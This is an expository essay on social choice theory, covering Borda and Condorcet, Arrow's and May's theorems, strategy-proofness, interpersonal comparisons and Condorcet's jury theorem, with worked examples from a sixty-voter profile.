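# Combining the rankings of many principals: social choice theory and the use of auxiliary information in voting

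## What does it mean to combine rankings, and can the result be right or wrong?

Social choice theory is the study of how a group of people who disagree can arrive at one choice or ranking for the whole group. It applies to elections, juries, hiring committees, prize panels and any other procedure that combines several rankings into one. Its mathematics began with two members of the Academy of Sciences in Paris who published criticisms of the ordinary way of holding elections, the naval officer Jean-Charles de Borda in 1784 and the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. Their work was then forgotten. *The French Connection* (Barnett, 2021) quotes the political scientist Iain McLean as saying that scholars have discovered the theory of voting four times and lost it three times. The most recent to discover it was the economist Kenneth Arrow, who proved in 1951 that no method of combining rankings of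 three or more options can meet a short list of conditions that each look reasonable.

The *alternatives* are the options to choose from, such as candidates, laws, papers or places to go. Each *voter* ranks them, and the voters' rankings together form the *profile*. Voters are the most common kind of *principal*, a person or body whose preferences or judgments a system ought to serve. A *voting rule* is a function that takes a profile, and possibly other information, and returns a winner or a ranking. *Ranked Voting on Social Networks* (Procaccia, Shah and Sodomka, 2015) gives the usual formal version, in which a vote is a linear order of the alternatives, meaning that it ranks all of them without ties, and a rule must return an answer for every profile.

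A ranking is an *ordinal* vote, which gives only an order. A *cardinal* vote gives numbers whose differences mean something. A voter who scores A at 9, B at 8 and C at 2 likes A and B almost equally and C much less. A voter who scores them 9, 3 and 2 likes A far more than the other two, but both cast the same ordinal vote, A>B>C. In *Theories of the General Interest and the Logical Problem of Aggregation*, the French mathematician Guilbaud (1952) explains that Condorcet and his successors discarded this extra information because only the order can be observed directly. Voters struggle to put their opinions into numbers, and even when they can, one voter's 8 may not mean the same as another's.

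### Sixty voters and four rules

Suppose that sixty voters rank three alternatives as follows.

| Number of voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | A | B | C |
| 17 | B | C | A |
| 2 | B | A | C |
| 10 | C | A | B |
| 8 | C | B | A |

Writers usually credit this profile to Condorcet, correctly. In Barnett's translation, the preface to his *Essai* of 1785 (page lxj) gives 23 votes to A, 19 to B and 18 to C, splits the 19 into 17 and 2 and the 18 into 10 and 8, and reports majorities of 42, 35 and 33. The translated text mistakenly says that 17 of B's supporters prefer B to C. All 19 must, since they put B first, and the majorities are correct only if the 17 prefer C to A. Guilbaud prints the same five groups as Condorcet's second example, "with the numbers slightly changed". His counts match the translation, so he probably means that Condorcet changed them from his first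 example, a few pages earlier. The two examples are easy to confuse because they have the same first-place totals.

*Plurality* elects the alternative with the most first places, which here is A, with 23, even though 25 voters put A last. It ignores everything below the top line of the ballot, and Condorcet's first example shows the problem with this. The first places are again split 23, 19 and 18 among A, B and C, but all of A's supporters rank C above B, all of B's rank C above A, and 16 of C's 18 rank B above A. C would beat A by 37 to 23 and B by 41 to 19, as Barnett points out, but C comes last under plurality. Borda had made the same objection a year earlier, using an example with 21 voters, 13 of whom put the plurality winner last. He compared the two losers to athletes who exhaust each other and then lose to a weaker third.

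Borda's remedy was to give points for every position, with three for a first place, two for a second and one for a third. He then described a second method, which holds a separate election between each pair of alternatives and adds up the votes each alternative receives, and proved that the two methods always agree. With three alternatives, a voter's top choice wins two of that voter's pairwise comparisons, the middle one wins one and the bottom one wins none, which is one point less for each position than on Borda's scale. So the *Borda score* of an alternative is the number of pairwise comparisons it wins, summed over all voters. B has 19 first places and 31 second places, so it scores 2 × 19 + 31 = 69, while A scores 58 and C scores 53. The *Borda count* therefore elects B, which only ten voters put last.

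The voters gave only an order, however, so the Borda count has to assume the distances between alternatives. It treats the step from first to second as equal to the step from second to third for every voter. Guilbaud doubts that adding up ranks in this way means anything. Condorcet objected that the count can reject an alternative that would beat each of its rivals head to head. Barnett gives Condorcet's example of 81 voters, with 30 for A>B>C, 1 for A>C>B, 29 for B>A>C, 10 for B>C>A, 10 for C>A>B and 1 for C>B>A. A beats B by 41 to 40 and C by 60 to 21, yet B wins on Borda scores, 109 to 101. A defender of Borda can answer that a one-vote margin is a weak reason to prefer A, especially when B does better against C (69 to 12) than A does.

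Condorcet wanted to decide elections by *pairwise majority*. For each pair of alternatives, count how many voters rank one above the other, note which one wins, and discard the totals. An alternative that wins all its pairs is a *Condorcet winner*. In the sixty-voter profile there is none:

- A beats B by 33 to 27;
- B beats C by 42 to 18;
- C beats A by 35 to 25.

This is a *Condorcet cycle*, in which the group has no consistent order even though every voter does. The three pairwise votes can come out in eight ways, of which six give a ranking and two form a cycle. Guilbaud attributes the cycle to the three majorities being different sets of people, with no voter in all three. Whichever option the group chooses, a majority prefers another: if it picks A, 35 voters prefer C; if C, 42 prefer B; if B, 33 prefer A.

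The *Kemeny rule*, named after the mathematician John Kemeny, always produces a ranking. It counts how many of the voters' pairwise comparisons agree with each possible ranking and returns the ranking with the highest count. Sixty voters make three comparisons each, so the highest possible count is 180.

| Ranking | Agreements on A and B | Agreements on B and C | Agreements on A and C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
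| B>C>A | 27 | 42 | 35 | 104 |
| A>B>C | 33 | 42 | 25 | 100 |
| B>A>C | 27 | 42 | 25 | 94 |
| C>A>B | 33 | 18 | 35 | 86 |
| C>B>A | 27 | 18 | 35 | 80 |
| A>C>B | 33 | 18 | 25 | 76 |

B>C>A wins by four. The rule overrides the narrowest of the three majorities, the 33 who rank A above B. Condorcet proposed something close to this. When the majorities contradict one another, his method removes the ones with the least support until the rest are consistent. Here that means dropping "A is better than B", which again leaves B>C>A. With more than three alternatives, his instructions are so vague that scholars have complained about them ever since, though Barnett notes that the economist H. P. Young read them as a method for finding the ranking most likely to be true.

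### Compromise and estimation

So A wins under plurality, B wins under Borda and Kemeny, and pairwise majority yields no winner. Whether any of these results is correct depends on what the sixty people were doing when they voted.

Suppose the voters belong to a walking club and are choosing between the coast (A), the mountains (B) and a city (C) for a holiday together. A member who puts the coast first is reporting what she would enjoy, and nobody can tell her she is wrong. Choosing between plurality and Borda then means deciding how to treat the members' wishes, and the best outcome is the one that serves those wishes best. This is *subjective social choice*. Now suppose the voters are reviewers ranking three papers for a prize that will go to the soundest. Each ranking is a judgment about the papers and may be mistaken. The vote is meant to identify the soundest paper, and a rule is good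 to the extent that its answers come close to the truth. This is *objective social choice*. Pitis and Zhang (2020), in *Objective Social Choice*, call the first "collective compromise" and the second "collective estimation". In their formal version, each alternative has a true quality, expressed as a number, that the voters observe imperfectly, and the rule has to estimate the truth from their votes.

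For the walking club, the cycle is an inconvenient fact about the members' tastes, not a mistake. But if the reviewers' papers have any order of merit, at least one of the three majorities must be wrong, because no order can put A above B, B above C and C above A. Condorcet wrote, in a passage that Barnett translates, that contradictory results can arise only if the voters' opinions are uncertain. He had estimation in mind throughout his book, which deals with juries as well as elections. He thought that an assembly could choose the wrong law or candidate much as a jury can convict an innocent man. The right choice, in his view, was the one that would best serve the common good. He also recognized that some votes are not estimates. In a posthumous text of 1795, cited by Guilbaud, he distinguishes elections that express a wish from elections that express a judgment of the candidates' ability.

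Guilbaud also warns that believing in a true quality does not require wanting numerical votes. This still seems to me to need repeating, since people tend to assume that the two go together.

Whether alternatives have a true quality is a separate question from whether voters can report more than an order. A reviewer can believe that papers have a real, measurable quality and still only be able to rank them. Some estimation models assume this. Procaccia and colleagues, for instance, give every alternative a numerical true quality but let voters submit only rankings. They say the view of voting as estimation is becoming more popular again, partly because of computer systems that combine many fallible answers, such as a set of Go programs voting on the next move.

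The objective reading needs some standard apart from the votes. Pitis and Zhang mention direct evaluation of the alternatives and analysis after the event, which might show that a prize-winning paper's results fail to replicate or that a company's policy lost money. If nothing beyond the votes could show that the group had chosen badly, it is hard to see what the votes would be estimates of.

Many real decisions involve both taste and fact, because people's preferences depend on what they want and what they believe. A walker may rank the coast first because she likes the sea, or because she wrongly thinks it never rains there in May. Reviewers who agree on every fact about three papers may still disagree about how to weigh originality against rigour, which is closer to a difference of taste. A ranking does not separate these influences, so a single ballot can reflect both a voter's wishes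 and her mistaken beliefs.

An AI system has several principals when it must serve the preferences or judgments of more than one person or body. For example, a household robot may take instructions from everyone in the house. Pitis and Zhang use this robot to illustrate when combining rankings can be treated as estimating a right answer, because its principals form their opinions from different experience and can communicate them only as rankings.

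### What a rule can use besides the votes

*Auxiliary information* is anything a voting rule can use besides the votes. It may concern the voters, such as how many papers in the field each reviewer has read, or the alternatives, such as whether another laboratory has reproduced each paper's main result. In Pitis and Zhang's notation, a rule that uses only votes takes its input from X, the set of possible votes, while a rule that also uses auxiliary information takes its input from X × C, where C is the set of possible contexts.

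Pitis and Zhang argue that without C, a rule should satisfy *anonymity*, meaning it should treat all voters alike. If an expert reviewer and a novice disagree and submit unsigned ballots, the pile of ballots is the same whichever of them wrote which, so a rule that uses only the pile must give the same result in both cases. It could give one ballot extra weight only because of its place in the pile. Signatures would not help if nobody knew anything about the people who signed. The voters may in fact differ in reliability, but nothing in the rule's input reflects the difference. The argument no longer applies once there is information about the voters' reliability. Equal votes in a national election rest on fairness instead, and they accept that estimation may be the wrong approach there.

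A single fact about the voters can resolve the cycle in the sixty-voter profile. Suppose the profile is the vote on the prize, and the organisers discover that the ten reviewers who ranked the papers C>A>B never opened paper B. If the organisers set those ten ballots aside, B beats A by 27 to 23 and C by 42 to 8, so the cycle disappears. A rule that uses only the rankings could also discard every C>A>B ballot, but it would be discounting an opinion for its content, with no evidence that the people who held it knew less than the others.

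## Why does no voting rule meet every reasonable condition?

With only two alternatives, plurality, the Borda count, the Kemeny rule and pairwise majority are all the same rule, and in 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that it has no rival. Write a vote for A as 1 and a vote for B as −1, and let f(v₁, …, vₙ) equal 1 if A wins, −1 if B wins and 0 if they tie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* lists May's four conditions:

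- *Universal domain*: f gives a result for every combination of votes.
- *Anonymity*: the result stays the same when voters exchange ballots.
- *Neutrality*: f(−v₁, …, −vₙ) = −f(v₁, …, vₙ), so if every voter switches sides, the result switches too.
- *Positive responsiveness*: if A wins or ties, and then some voters switch from B to A, A wins outright.

Majority rule satisfies all four conditions, and no other rule does. With sixty voters, for example, anonymity means that only the number of votes on each side matters. If the split is 30 to 30, reversing every ballot leaves the numbers unchanged, so neutrality forces a tie. If one voter then switches to A, positive responsiveness makes A the winner at 31 to 29, and A keeps winning as more voters switch. A similar argument covers odd numbers of voters. Some institutions break a condition on purpose. A court that convicts only on a two-thirds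 vote breaks neutrality because it presumes innocence, and a company that counts votes by shares breaks anonymity.

### Arrow's theorem

A third alternative makes cycles possible, as in the sixty-voter profile. Borda, Condorcet and their successors had looked for faults in particular rules, whereas Arrow began with the conditions and asked which rules could meet them. Let x Rᵢ y mean that voter i ranks x at least as high as y, and x Pᵢ y that she ranks x strictly higher. R and P without a subscript describe the group's ranking, which the rule F produces from the profile.

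| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | The rule works for every possible profile. | F(R₁, …, Rₙ) exists for every list of rankings |
| Ordering | The result is a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle. | x R y or y R x; if x R y and y R z, then x R z |
| Weak Pareto | If every voter ranks x above y, so does the group. | If x Pᵢ y for all i, then x P y |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The group's order of x and y depends only on how the voters order x and y. | If Rᵢ and Rᵢ* agree on x and y for all i, then x R y exactly when x R* y |
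| Non-dictatorship | There is no voter whose strict preferences always prevail. | No i is such that, for every profile and all x and y, x Pᵢ y implies x P y |

By Arrow's theorem, no rule satisfies all five conditions when there are two or more voters and three or more alternatives. A rule can satisfy any four of them. Pairwise majority fails only ordering, and the Borda count fails only independence. Copying one voter's ranking fails only non-dictatorship, and returning the same ranking regardless of the ballots fails only weak Pareto.

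The usual proof relies on the idea of a decisive group of voters. A group is *decisive* if, for every pair x and y, the collective ranking puts x above y whenever all the group's members do, however the others rank them. By weak Pareto, the group of all voters is decisive. The proof then shows in two steps that some single voter must be decisive too.

*A group that decides one pair against opposition decides every pair.* Suppose that in some profile the members of a group G all rank A above B, everyone else ranks B above A, and the collective ranking puts A above B. By independence, the collective ranking puts A above B whenever voters divide this way on A and B. Now let the members of G rank A>B>C, and let everyone else rank B above both A and C, with A and C in either order. The collective ranking puts A above B, because voters divide on that pair as before, and B above C, because they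 are unanimous. Since the collective ranking must be an ordering, it also puts A above C. The other voters' rankings of A and C were left open, and by independence only rankings of A and C affect the result for that pair. So whenever all members of G rank A above C, the collective ranking does too, however everyone else votes. Repeating the argument with other alternatives extends this to every pair, so G is decisive.

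*A decisive group contains a smaller one.* Take a decisive group G with at least two members, split it into two parts, G₁ and G₂, and consider this profile:

- G₁ ranks A>B>C;
- G₂ ranks C>A>B;
- everyone outside G ranks B>C>A.

All of G put A above B, so the collective ranking does too. If it puts C below A, then G₁ has prevailed on A over C against everyone else, and by the previous step G₁ is decisive. If C is level with A or higher, it is above B, so G₂ has prevailed on C over B against everyone else, and G₂ is decisive. Either way a smaller group is decisive, and repeating the split eventually leaves a single decisive voter, who is a dictator.

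The profile in the second step is a Condorcet cycle. A rule that must always produce a ranking, and must compare each pair of options independently of the other options, can resolve the cycle only by letting one group of voters prevail over everyone else.

The Borda count avoids dictatorship because its ordering of two options also depends on where voters rank the others. In the sixty-voter profile, B beat A by 69 points to 58. Suppose that twelve of the seventeen voters who rank B>C>A change to B>A>C and nobody else changes their ranking. A gains twelve points and C loses twelve, so A now beats B by 70 to 69, even though no voter has changed their order of A and B.

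Whether this is a fault depends on what independence is for. Arrow gave the example of a candidate who dies after the ballots are in. He argued that the choice among the survivors should not depend on how people ranked the dead candidate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) replies that nobody's preferences change in that story, whereas the condition compares profiles in which they do. It also cites Gerry Mackie's objection that "irrelevant" covers too much. In the American election of 2000, Ralph Nader was on the ballot and voters' opinions of him were on record, yet the condition forbids using those opinions to compare Gore with Bush. Similarly, the twelve voters above have raised A from last place to second, and it is hard to see why a voting rule should ignore that change.

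Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, offers a weaker condition that the Borda count satisfies. If every voter keeps the same order of x and y, and the same number of alternatives between them, the winner must not switch from one to the other. The twelve voters moved an alternative out from between B and A, so the weaker condition allows the winner to change. Anyone who shares Guilbaud's doubts about adding up ranks will not find this condition persuasive.

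### Voters who gain by misreporting

A better argument for independence is that rules without it encourage voters to submit false rankings. A rule is *strategy-proof* if no voter can ever get a winner she prefers by submitting a false ranking. The philosopher Allan Gibbard (1973) and the economist Mark Satterthwaite (1975) proved independently that if a rule accepts every profile, always picks exactly one winner and lets at least three alternatives win, then it is strategy-proof only if it is a dictatorship.

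The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with three voters and four alternatives. One voter's true ranking is A>B>C>D, and the other two rank B>A>C>D. If all three vote honestly, B beats A by 8 Borda points to 7. If the first voter instead submits A>C>D>B, B falls to 6 points and A, her favourite, wins with 7. The result between A and B changes even though no voter has changed their order on the ballot, so the example also shows that Borda's rule violates independence. Borda is said to have answered critics who raised the problem of false ballots by saying that his scheme was for honest people. Nicholas of Cusa, who recommended a similar method in the fifteenth century for choosing Holy Roman Emperors, wanted the electors to swear oaths first.

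The theorem shows that in some profile a voter can gain by lying, but not that voters can find the opportunity. The liar in the example has to know how the others will vote. If nine of the 23 voters who rank A>B>C in the sixty-voter profile try the same trick and write A>C>B, B drops to 60 points and C climbs to 62, while A stays on 58, so the nine elect the alternative they like least. For some rules, working out a profitable lie is also computationally hard, as Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proved in 1989. This hardness protects less than it seems to, because it concerns the worst case, and a committee of five can usually work out its options by hand.

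### Restricting the preferences, or drawing lots

Both theorems assume that voters may hold any preferences, but actual preferences are often more restricted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with three bears sharing a pot of porridge. Papa ranks hot>warm>cold, Mama cold>warm>hot and Baby warm>hot>cold. If the options are ordered from cold to hot, each bear has one favourite and ranks the other options lower the further they are from it on either side. Such a profile is *single-peaked*, which formally means that the options can be placed on a line so that, whenever y lies between x and z, no voter ranks both x and z at least as high as y.

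The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that with an odd number of voters a single-peaked profile never produces a majority cycle. The winner is the favourite of the *median voter*, whose favourite has as many other voters' favourites on one side as on the other. She prefers her favourite to any option on its right, and so does everyone whose favourite lies further left. Together they are a majority, so her favourite beats every option on its right. The same argument works for options on the left. In the example, Baby is the median bear, and warm porridge beats hot and beats cold, each by two votes to one.

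With three alternatives on a line, a profile is single-peaked only if nobody ranks the middle one last. In the sixty-voter profile, 25 people put A last, 25 put C last and 10 put B last, so the profile isn't single-peaked in any order. Morreau (2025), in *Notes to Arrow’s Theorem*, makes the same point about the three-voter version of Condorcet's cycle. The ten who put B last all rank C>A>B, and the prize organisers set their ballots aside. Without those ballots, the profile is single-peaked on the line A–B–C and the median favourite is B, which is why the cycle disappeared.

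Choosing the median favourite also discourages lying. A voter whose favourite is to the left of the median can change the result only by claiming a favourite to the right of it, which moves the winner further from her real favourite. But this depends on voters having single-peaked preferences, which the designer of a rule cannot impose. Single-peakedness is plausible for tax rates and much less so for papers that differ in originality, rigour and topic. Discussion may help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites experiments that recorded people's preferences before and after deliberation and found results consistent with a move towards single-peakedness, but it adds that the question needs more empirical work.

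Another way to avoid the impossibility results is to draw one ballot at random and adopt it. A voter's ballot then matters only if it is drawn, and in that case the group adopts her ranking, so she has no reason to lie. Every voter has the same chance of being drawn, and the probability that the group ranks x above y depends only on how many voters do, which is a version of independence. But the result is often poor. In the sixty-voter profile, A would have a 38 per cent chance of winning although 25 voters put A last, and a compromise that everyone ranked second could never win. Gibbard later proved that hardly any other random rule is strategy-proof if it must also never pick an alternative that every voter ranks below the same other alternative. Maximal lotteries, which set the odds by the sizes of the pairwise majorities, are not strategy-proof. A walking club might accept a lottery as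 a fair way to settle a difference in taste, but a prize panel would have less reason to, because drawing one reviewer's ballot discards the other fifty-nine judgments.

### How much information the rule may use

The economist Amartya Sen attributed Arrow's result to how little information the rule receives, since Arrow allowed it only rankings. Sen replaced each ranking with a function Wᵢ, where Wᵢ(x) is a number representing person i's welfare under x, and asked which facts about these numbers are meaningful. Suppose three members of the walking club get the following welfare from two holidays.

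| | Coast | Mountains |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 6 | 5 |
| Ben | 6 | 5 |
| Cara | 1 | 9 |

The coast wins a vote by two to one, but adding up the numbers favors the mountains by 19 to 13. Nobody could tell from the rankings alone that Cara has so much more at stake. The worst-case loss of welfare from not knowing how much each person has at stake is called distortion.

Cardinal numbers are not sufficient, however. Suppose each person's scale is private, so that Wᵢ and aWᵢ + b carry the same information for any b and any positive a, and a and b can differ between people. Then we can divide Cara's numbers by ten, which gives 0.1 and 0.9, and the coast wins the sum by 12.1 to 10.9. Sen proved in 1970 that Arrow's impossibility still holds in this setting. Independence lets the rule use only each person's two numbers for the pair in question, and a suitable choice of a and b can turn Cara's 1 and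 9 into 0 and 1, 5 and 6, or any other two numbers with the larger one second. Only the order of the two numbers stays fixed, so the rule has no more information about the pair than it had in Arrow's original setting.

The impossibility disappears once some comparison between people is meaningful, and different comparisons make different rules available. If gains and losses are comparable, so that a point for Cara is worth a fixed number of points for Ann, the *utilitarian* rule can add them up. If levels are comparable, the group can follow *maximin*, a version of the philosopher John Rawls's principle, and choose the option under which the worst-off person does best. Maximin again selects the mountains, where the lowest score is 5, over the coast, where it is 1. If there is only a common zero, such as a poverty line, the group can count how many people fall below it. All of these rules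 satisfy Arrow's conditions, restated for welfare numbers.

Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, call richer information of this kind the most promising way out of Arrow's theorem. But Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, argues that even when both levels and differences are comparable, the rules that escape the impossibility have to ignore a range of questions about distribution.

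The same remedy can use grades, which require less information from voters than cardinal numbers. If voters grade each alternative from "excellent" to "terrible" and the group ranks alternatives by their median grades, the rule meets Arrow's conditions, restated for grades. Arrow acknowledged late in life that his framework had left this possibility out. But the grades must mean the same thing to everyone, so the problem of comparing different voters' judgments remains in another form.

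### Harsanyi's weighted sum

The utilitarian rule is one of several that comparability permits. Harsanyi's *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility* (1955) gives a reason to prefer it, starting from choices under risk. If Ann's preferences over lotteries are consistent enough, they have a *von Neumann–Morgenstern* utility function u, which means that she prefers one lottery to another exactly when its expected utility is higher, as Pivato sets out in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*. Suppose that she likes A best and C worst, and is indifferent between getting B for certain and a lottery with a 70 per cent chance of A and a 30 per cent chance of C. Setting u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0 then gives u(B) = 0.7.

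Mongin (1994) states the theorem in a sentence. Suppose that every individual has such a utility function uᵢ, that the group (or an impartial observer) has one too, u, and that *Pareto indifference* holds: if every individual is indifferent between two options, so is the group. Then

u = Σ aᵢuᵢ + b,

where the aᵢ are fixed weights and b is a constant.

Pareto indifference means that two lotteries have the same value for the group if they give everyone the same expected utilities, so the group's utility can depend only on the list of individual utilities. If a coin toss decides between two lotteries, each person's expected utility is the average of her expected utilities from the two, and the group's expected utility is likewise an average. The function from individual utilities to group utility therefore preserves averages, so it must be a weighted sum plus a constant.

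Harsanyi's theorem establishes that the group's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities, but it doesn't determine the weights. Pareto indifference allows even negative weights, so writers often add the condition that the group must prefer whatever everyone prefers. Requiring everybody to count equally doesn't determine the weights either, because multiplying Cara's utilities by ten and dividing her weight by ten leaves the group's ranking unchanged. Equal weights are meaningful only once the utilities are on a common scale, which requires the comparison between people that Arrow had refused to make. Harsanyi held that whether the weights have an objective basis depends on how much factual information about the individuals is available.

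It is also unclear whether the sum measures well-being. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* discusses what John Broome calls the standard objection, that the theorem may not support utilitarianism at all unless the utility numbers are connected to well-being. Ann's 0.7 may show that B is nearly as good for her as A, or only that she dislikes gambling. Sen made similar criticisms and, according to Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), concluded that Harsanyi's theorems are hardly relevant to social ethics. Fleurbaey and Mongin reply by starting from a utilitarian ordering of risk-free options and assuming that it extends to lotteries in a way that respects Harsanyi's conditions. The theorem then does give a weighted utilitarian sum for evaluating social states. The reply seems sound given its assumptions, but a critic can reject the extension to lotteries and therefore the conclusion.

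The main objection to comparing people's utilities is that utility is a magnitude in a person's mind, so, as Arrow wrote, "it seems to make no sense to add the utility of one individual" to that of another. Ann's choices reveal her preferences, but she would make the same choices whichever scale an observer used to measure those preferences. One popular remedy is to give everyone's best option the value 1 and everyone's worst the value 0. With two holidays, this gives the same result as a majority vote, two to one for the coast. It also treats someone content with cheap food and someone satisfied only by caviar as equally well off when each gets their favourite meal.

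A more modest reply is that a decision may need only a rough comparison. Let one point on Cara's scale be worth c points on Ann's and Ben's. The coast then scores 12 + c and the mountains 10 + 9c, so the mountains win whenever c is greater than a quarter. An observer needs to know only that c is above that threshold, and people often make judgments this rough about their friends. Sen called this partial comparability. It works when one person has much more at stake than the others, but closer cases still depend on a scale that nobody can observe.

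### Caring more and knowing more

A person's stake in a decision and the accuracy of her judgment can each be a reason to give her vote more weight, and the two are easy to confuse. Brighouse and Fleurbaey showed in 2010 that, on a two-way question, total utility is highest under a majority vote that weights each person in proportion to her stake, the difference between her welfare under the two outcomes. The stakes in the example are 1 for Ann, 1 for Ben and 8 for Cara, so Cara outvotes the others by 8 to 2, even if she knows nothing about mountains. Conversely, a reviewer may judge papers well without caring which one gets the prize.

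Arrow's framework leaves out how strongly people care, and adding that information resolves his problem if it is comparable between people. Adding information about accuracy doesn't resolve it, because once the organisers have assessed the reviewers and settled their weights, the rule is again a function from rankings to a ranking and must break one of the five conditions. Suppose the organisers find that the ten C>A>B reviewers are especially reliable and give each of them one and a half votes. The majorities still form a cycle: A beats B by 38 to 27, B beats C by 42 to 23, and C beats A by 40 to 25.

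When a vote is meant to estimate the truth, it matters which voters are accurate. Arrow's conditions are then justified only if they help the rule find the truth, and some of them may not. The Borda count violates independence, but it might be sensible to use comparisons with C as evidence about A. If one reviewer were certain to rank every set of papers correctly, the best rule would be a dictatorship that copies her ballot.

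## If one alternative really is best, which rule is most likely to find it?

Reviewers make mistakes, and the best rule depends on how often they make them and what kind they make. Condorcet began with two alternatives, one of which is better. Suppose an odd number of voters judge independently, each with the same probability p of being right. By *Condorcet's jury theorem*, if p is above one half, each added pair of voters makes a majority vote more likely to be right, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

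With p = 0.6 and three voters, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.648, slightly better than one voter alone. With 101 voters the figure is about 0.98.

The improvement arises because additional voters are more likely to correct a mistake than to cause one. When two voters join a single voter, they change the result only if both disagree with her. They correct a mistake of hers with probability 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.144 and overrule a correct judgment with probability 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.096, a net gain of 0.048. In a larger group, two new voters can change the result only when the majority is a single vote. They are then still p/(1 − p) times as likely to correct the group as to mislead it, which is 1.5 times here.

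When p is below one half, that ratio is less than one, and each added pair of voters makes the group less likely to be right. At p = 0.4, three voters are right with probability 0.352, and 101 voters with probability about 0.02. So the theorem does not favor large electorates in general, because whether voters do better than a coin toss depends on the voters and the question. The theorem also assumes that voters judge independently, and people who copy one another add fewer independent judgments than ballots.

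The same probabilities let us infer the truth from the votes. Young (1994), in *Optimal Group Decisions*, takes a hundred voters with p = 0.6 who split 55 to 45 in favour of A. If A is better, the probability of this split is proportional to 0.6⁵⁵ × 0.4⁴⁵, and if B is better, to 0.6⁴⁵ × 0.4⁵⁵. The split is therefore 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, times as probable if A is better. This makes A the *maximum likelihood estimate*, the alternative whose being better would make the observed votes most probable. The ratio depends only on the margin of ten votes, so for voters of this accuracy a split of 505 to 495 is as strong evidence as a unanimous vote of ten.

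The probability that an estimate is correct depends on how plausible each answer was before the vote, as well as on the likelihood. Young seems to have confused this probability with the likelihood in another example, where he puts the chance that a defendant is innocent below one in fifty thousand if twelve jurors with p = 0.6 all vote to convict. That is the chance that all twelve would convict an innocent person, 0.4¹². But such jurors would rarely all convict a guilty person either (0.6¹² is about one in 460). If guilt and innocence were equally plausible before the vote, the odds of guilt after it are 1.5¹² to one, so the chance of innocence is about one in 131.

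### From pairs to whole rankings

With three or more alternatives, the estimate needs a *noise model*, an assumption about how votes depart at random from the truth. Condorcet's own assumption now bears the name of the statistician Colin Mallows. In the *Mallows model* there is a true ranking, and each voter compares every pair of alternatives separately, getting each comparison right with probability p > ½. If the comparisons form a cycle, the voter discards them all and starts again. When the true ranking is A>B>C and p = 0.6, the possible votes have these probabilities:

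| Vote | Correct comparisons | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A>B>C | 3 | 28.4% |
| A>C>B, B>A>C | 2 | 18.9% each |
| B>C>A, C>A>B | 1 | 12.6% each |
| C>B>A | 0 | 8.4% |

Each further mistake divides the probability of a vote by p/(1 − p), here 1.5. Since the voters are independent, the probability of a whole profile is the product of the probabilities of its votes. Let S(R) be the number of pairwise comparisons in the profile that agree with a ranking R, out of N comparisons altogether. If R is the truth, the probability of the profile is proportional to

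p^S(R) × (1 − p)^(N − S(R)) = (1 − p)^N × (p/(1 − p))^S(R).

Discarding cycles changes this by a factor that is the same for every R, so it does not affect the comparison. Because p/(1 − p) is greater than one, the most likely ranking is the one with the most agreements, which is the ranking the Kemeny rule returns.

Young applies this to the same sixty-voter profile, with the alternatives as three policies for reducing crime. B>C>A has 104 agreements and A>B>C has 100, so at p = 0.6 the votes are 1.5⁴, or about five, times as probable under B>C>A as under A>B>C. If all six rankings were equally plausible beforehand, then after the votes B>C>A has a probability of 82 per cent, A>B>C 16 per cent and B>A>C a little over 1 per cent. The value of p does not affect which ranking is most probable, but it does affect how confident anyone should be in that ranking. At p = 0.51 the votes are only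 1.17 times as probable under B>C>A as under A>B>C.

The Kemeny rule also keeps part of Arrow's independence condition. If some alternatives are adjacent in the collective ranking, removing all the others leaves their order unchanged. In the ranking B>C>A, for example, B still beats C if A withdraws, and C still beats A if B withdraws, because both pairs are adjacent. B and A are not adjacent, and they change places if C withdraws. A strategist therefore cannot reorder the leading alternatives by adding weak ones, which is possible under the Borda count. In an example of Young's with a hundred voters, adding three weak alternatives changes the Borda order from B>A>C to C>A>B.

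According to Young, the Kemeny rule is the only ranking rule that has this property and also satisfies anonymity, neutrality, weak Pareto and *reinforcement*, which means that if two groups voting separately arrive at the same ranking, they also arrive at it when they vote together. Young also recommends the rule for reaching compromises. The Kemeny ranking has the fewest total disagreements with the ballots, which makes it a kind of median, and the walking club could want such a ranking without believing that holidays have a true order. The corresponding mean, which minimises the sum of the squared disagreements, is more sensitive to extreme ballots. In an example from Young, 21 of 41 voters rank A>B>C, but the mean is B>A>C.

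### The likeliest winner

A prize panel needs a winner more than a ranking, and the alternative most likely to be best is not always at the top of the most likely ranking. Condorcet believed that an alternative that beats every other head to head is the most likely to be best. *Condorcet's Theory of Voting* (Young, 1988) showed that this is not always true and that Borda's rule sometimes gives a better estimate of which alternative is best.

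This is because an alternative can come first in several possible rankings, and each adds to the probability that it is best. Let r = p/(1 − p), and suppose again that all rankings were equally plausible before the vote. The probability that x is best is proportional to the sum of r^S(R) over all rankings R that put x first.

Condorcet's example of 81 voters, in which A beats both rivals head to head but B wins on Borda scores, illustrates the point. Counting agreements gives

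- A first: A>B>C has 41 + 60 + 69 = 170 and A>C>B has 113;
- B first: B>A>C has 169 and B>C>A has 130.

So the probability that A is best is proportional to r¹⁷⁰ + r¹¹³, and the probability that B is best is proportional to r¹⁶⁹ + r¹³⁰. At p = 0.6, the smaller term in each sum is negligible, and A is 1.5 times as likely as B to be best. At p = 0.51, r is only about 1.04, so the smaller terms matter. The ranking B>C>A then adds enough to B's total to make B more likely to be best, with a probability of 50 per cent against 48 per cent for A. The two are equally likely to be best at p ≈ 0.515.

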